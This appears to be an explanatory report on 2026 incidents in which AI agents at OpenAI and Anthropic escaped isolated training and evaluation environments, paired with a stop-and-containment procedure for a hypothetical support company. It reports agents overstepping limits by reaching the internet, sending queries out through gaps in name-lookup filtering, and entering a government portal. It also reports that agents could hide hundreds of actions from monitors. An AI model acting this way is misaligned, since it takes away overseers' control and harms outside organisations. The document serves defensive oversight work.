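The large review relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set from other environments with internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth incident from January 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four incidents occurred in evaluations from the same partner. Anthropic now requires partners to meet certain conditions before they run unreleased models without safeguards.

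Irregular began its own investigation, but Anthropic chose to treat the repairs as its sole responsibility. This is sensible because when two organisations share a boundary, each can assume the other has tested it. If the support company hires an outside tester before the tools gate, their contract should name who tests the network and who checks the result. Neither company should start until both have seen that result.

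An intentional connection needs written limits too. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it gave agents live internet access so that they could download tools. It intended them to attack only a simulated network but did not specify what they could do on the internet. According to OpenAI, the model took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulation. The institute said the missing instruction may have contributed.

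### The failed stop on 20 September

In OpenAI's next escape, on 20 September, a research model in training used a gap in the filtering of name lookups to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, but the automatic stop then failed.

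Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's explanation that staff were unsure whether the run should have been stopped, because it had not stopped automatically as they expected. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after acknowledging the alarm. OpenAI's rule for its most severe alarms would have given them 30 minutes.

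The consequences appear to have been minor. After a successful test question, the agent sent 18 more, mostly about the author of a public blog post. But the delay would have been just as long if the agent had been sending stolen passwords.

OpenAI's safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The first assumption was wrong. The monitor caught this case, but Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitor had rated some similar cases less severely than OpenAI expected. Some reviews treated an agent's failure to get the information it sought as a sign that it had not reached the outside, even though its requests had left the isolated environment.

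OpenAI added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented this escape, and decided not to resume training that model. It also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. To avoid similar confusion over stopping a run, the support company should start a countdown when someone acknowledges an alarm and end it only when the control plane confirms that the job is no longer running.

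### What OpenAI's October report found

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company used its own agents to attack its defences (red-teaming) during the pause in training. The agents escaped from virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. The causes included mistakes in OpenAI's settings and previously unknown software flaws, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

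OpenAI relies on its monitors to notice any easy escape, but the monitors had weaknesses too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

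One of the flaws the agents found was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Its maintainers had fixed the fault in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. An operator running the latest release could therefore still have had the flaw. Checking version numbers is necessary, but attacks on the running system can reveal problems that a version check misses.

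The support company can't afford a campaign on this scale, but the outside tester it hires before the tools gate can also attack the serving machine, and do so again after any major change. The tester should start with full control inside the virtual machine, since the aim is to learn what happens after hostile code takes it over. The test should use invented customers and a copy of the payment system.

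### Who may stop a run

Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most serious alarms, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show that the alarm is false. If they instead had to prove that the alarm was real before pausing, an unclear case could run all night. OpenAI is also working on an automatic stop for evaluations when nobody answers the page.

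The support company separates the right to stop from the right to restart.

| Decision | Who may make it |
|---|---|
| Stop a job or cancel its credentials | Any on-call employee, alone, or the control plane |
| Declare an alarm false and let the job continue | Two on-call employees, with a written reason |
| Notify customers and other organisations | Security lead, or a deputy if the lead does not answer |
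| Restart the job | Everyone who signed its release |

No employee should be punished for stopping a run, even if the stop turns out to be unnecessary. Without that assurance, a junior employee will wait for a manager, and the 30 minutes may pass while the manager is asleep.

An automatic stop should also work when a message fails to arrive. The company gives the serving machine permission to run for one minute at a time, and the control plane has to renew it. If the host receives no renewal, it disconnects the network and pauses the machine. The job can't renew its own permission. However, a fault in the control plane also interrupts service. If the control plane works 99.9% of the time, customers would lose about 43 minutes of service a month. During an interruption, the gateway can send urgent requests to staff.

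### The stopping procedure

1. **Disconnect and pause.** The host removes the machine's network connection and then pauses it. Pausing preserves the contents of its ordinary memory, which switching it off would erase. For the support model, the gateway also stops delivering unfinished replies and tool requests.

2. **Cancel credentials.** Staff cancel every credential the job had or could have reached, and end sessions that are already open. They also replace any key that can create new credentials. Otherwise a leftover key, like those in OpenAI's shared cache, could let an intruder back in.

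3. **Preserve the evidence.** The control plane copies the disks, memory, settings and logs to storage that no job can read, and records their hashes. Investigators work on copies. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations to establish which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning changed and whether training had rewarded the behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so the company suspends the normal deletion dates for this material.

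4. **Trace every copy and output.** Staff list all checkpoints, adapters and models trained on the suspect model's replies, and block their use. By 23 July, OpenAI's teams had reported that all jobs using the affected family of models were shut down and the weights locked. On 29 July, it found another checkpoint from that family still running with little traffic. A search by hash is more reliable than asking each team what it is using.

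5. **Find who received the outputs.** The company serves about 2,100 requests an hour. If the last successful check was an hour before the alarm, staff have roughly that many replies to review, along with any refunds from the same period.

6. **Notify outsiders.** Staff contact any organisation whose systems or credentials the job may have touched, even if the investigation is incomplete. European data-protection law generally gives a company 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach of personal data.

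7. **Restart only after a new test.** The people who sign must know how the job crossed the boundary and which repair now blocks it. Staff repeat the original failure in a safe copy of the environment, then run all the usual checks. If they can't explain the failure, the job stays off.

Fast notice matters because the affected organisation may not know that anything has happened. Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July and notified the organisations three days later. By 30 July it had reached two of them, and neither had detected the activity. OpenAI took much longer after one of its agents entered an Australian government health-statistics portal on 18 June. It discovered the incident on 11 August and told the government on 10 September, 30 days after the discovery and 84 days after the incident. By late October, it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised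 activity by its agents.

### The cost of needless stops

The company can weigh a stop as it weighs a human approval, by comparing its cost with the harm it would probably prevent. Suppose a 30-minute pause in service delays 1,040 requests at a cost of $1 each, and a leak of customers' data would cost $200,000. The company should then pause for any leak alarm with more than about a 0.5% chance of being real. A pause would cost more than an error in one $50 refund, even if the error were certain, so staff can block that refund and leave the service running.

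A single rule for every alarm would therefore work badly. The company's two-stage monitor sends staff about 35 alarms a day, and pausing for 30 minutes after each would close the service for over 17 hours a day. The company pauses the whole service only for alarms that suggest a broken boundary, such as an unexpected connection, the use of a decoy or a change to monitoring. For a suspicious tool call, it turns off the tools but lets the model keep answering questions under review. It holds back any doubtful reply.

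Stopping the tuning job is much less disruptive than stopping inference, since no customer is waiting and a restart from the last checkpoint loses at most two hours. Staff should stop it for any alarm they can't explain immediately.

OpenAI has more to lose both from stopping a run needlessly and from failing to stop one in time. It paused reinforcement-learning training of its latest models intended for release for two weeks after the July incident, and it paused its most capable models again for 11 days in September. A company with thousands of jobs can't stop them all for every unusual event, but responders on 27 June had already traced the activity to a particular run and could have stopped it alone. A needless stop would have interrupted one evaluation, a smaller disruption than either pause, though this comparison benefits from hindsight.

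Frequent false stops may also lead staff to raise thresholds or look for ways around the alarm. The company should review every stop within a week and correct any rule that caused a needless one. It should also review the alarms after which staff let a job continue. If the rehearsals are slow or staff often declare alarms false without checking the records, fewer stops would weaken the containment.
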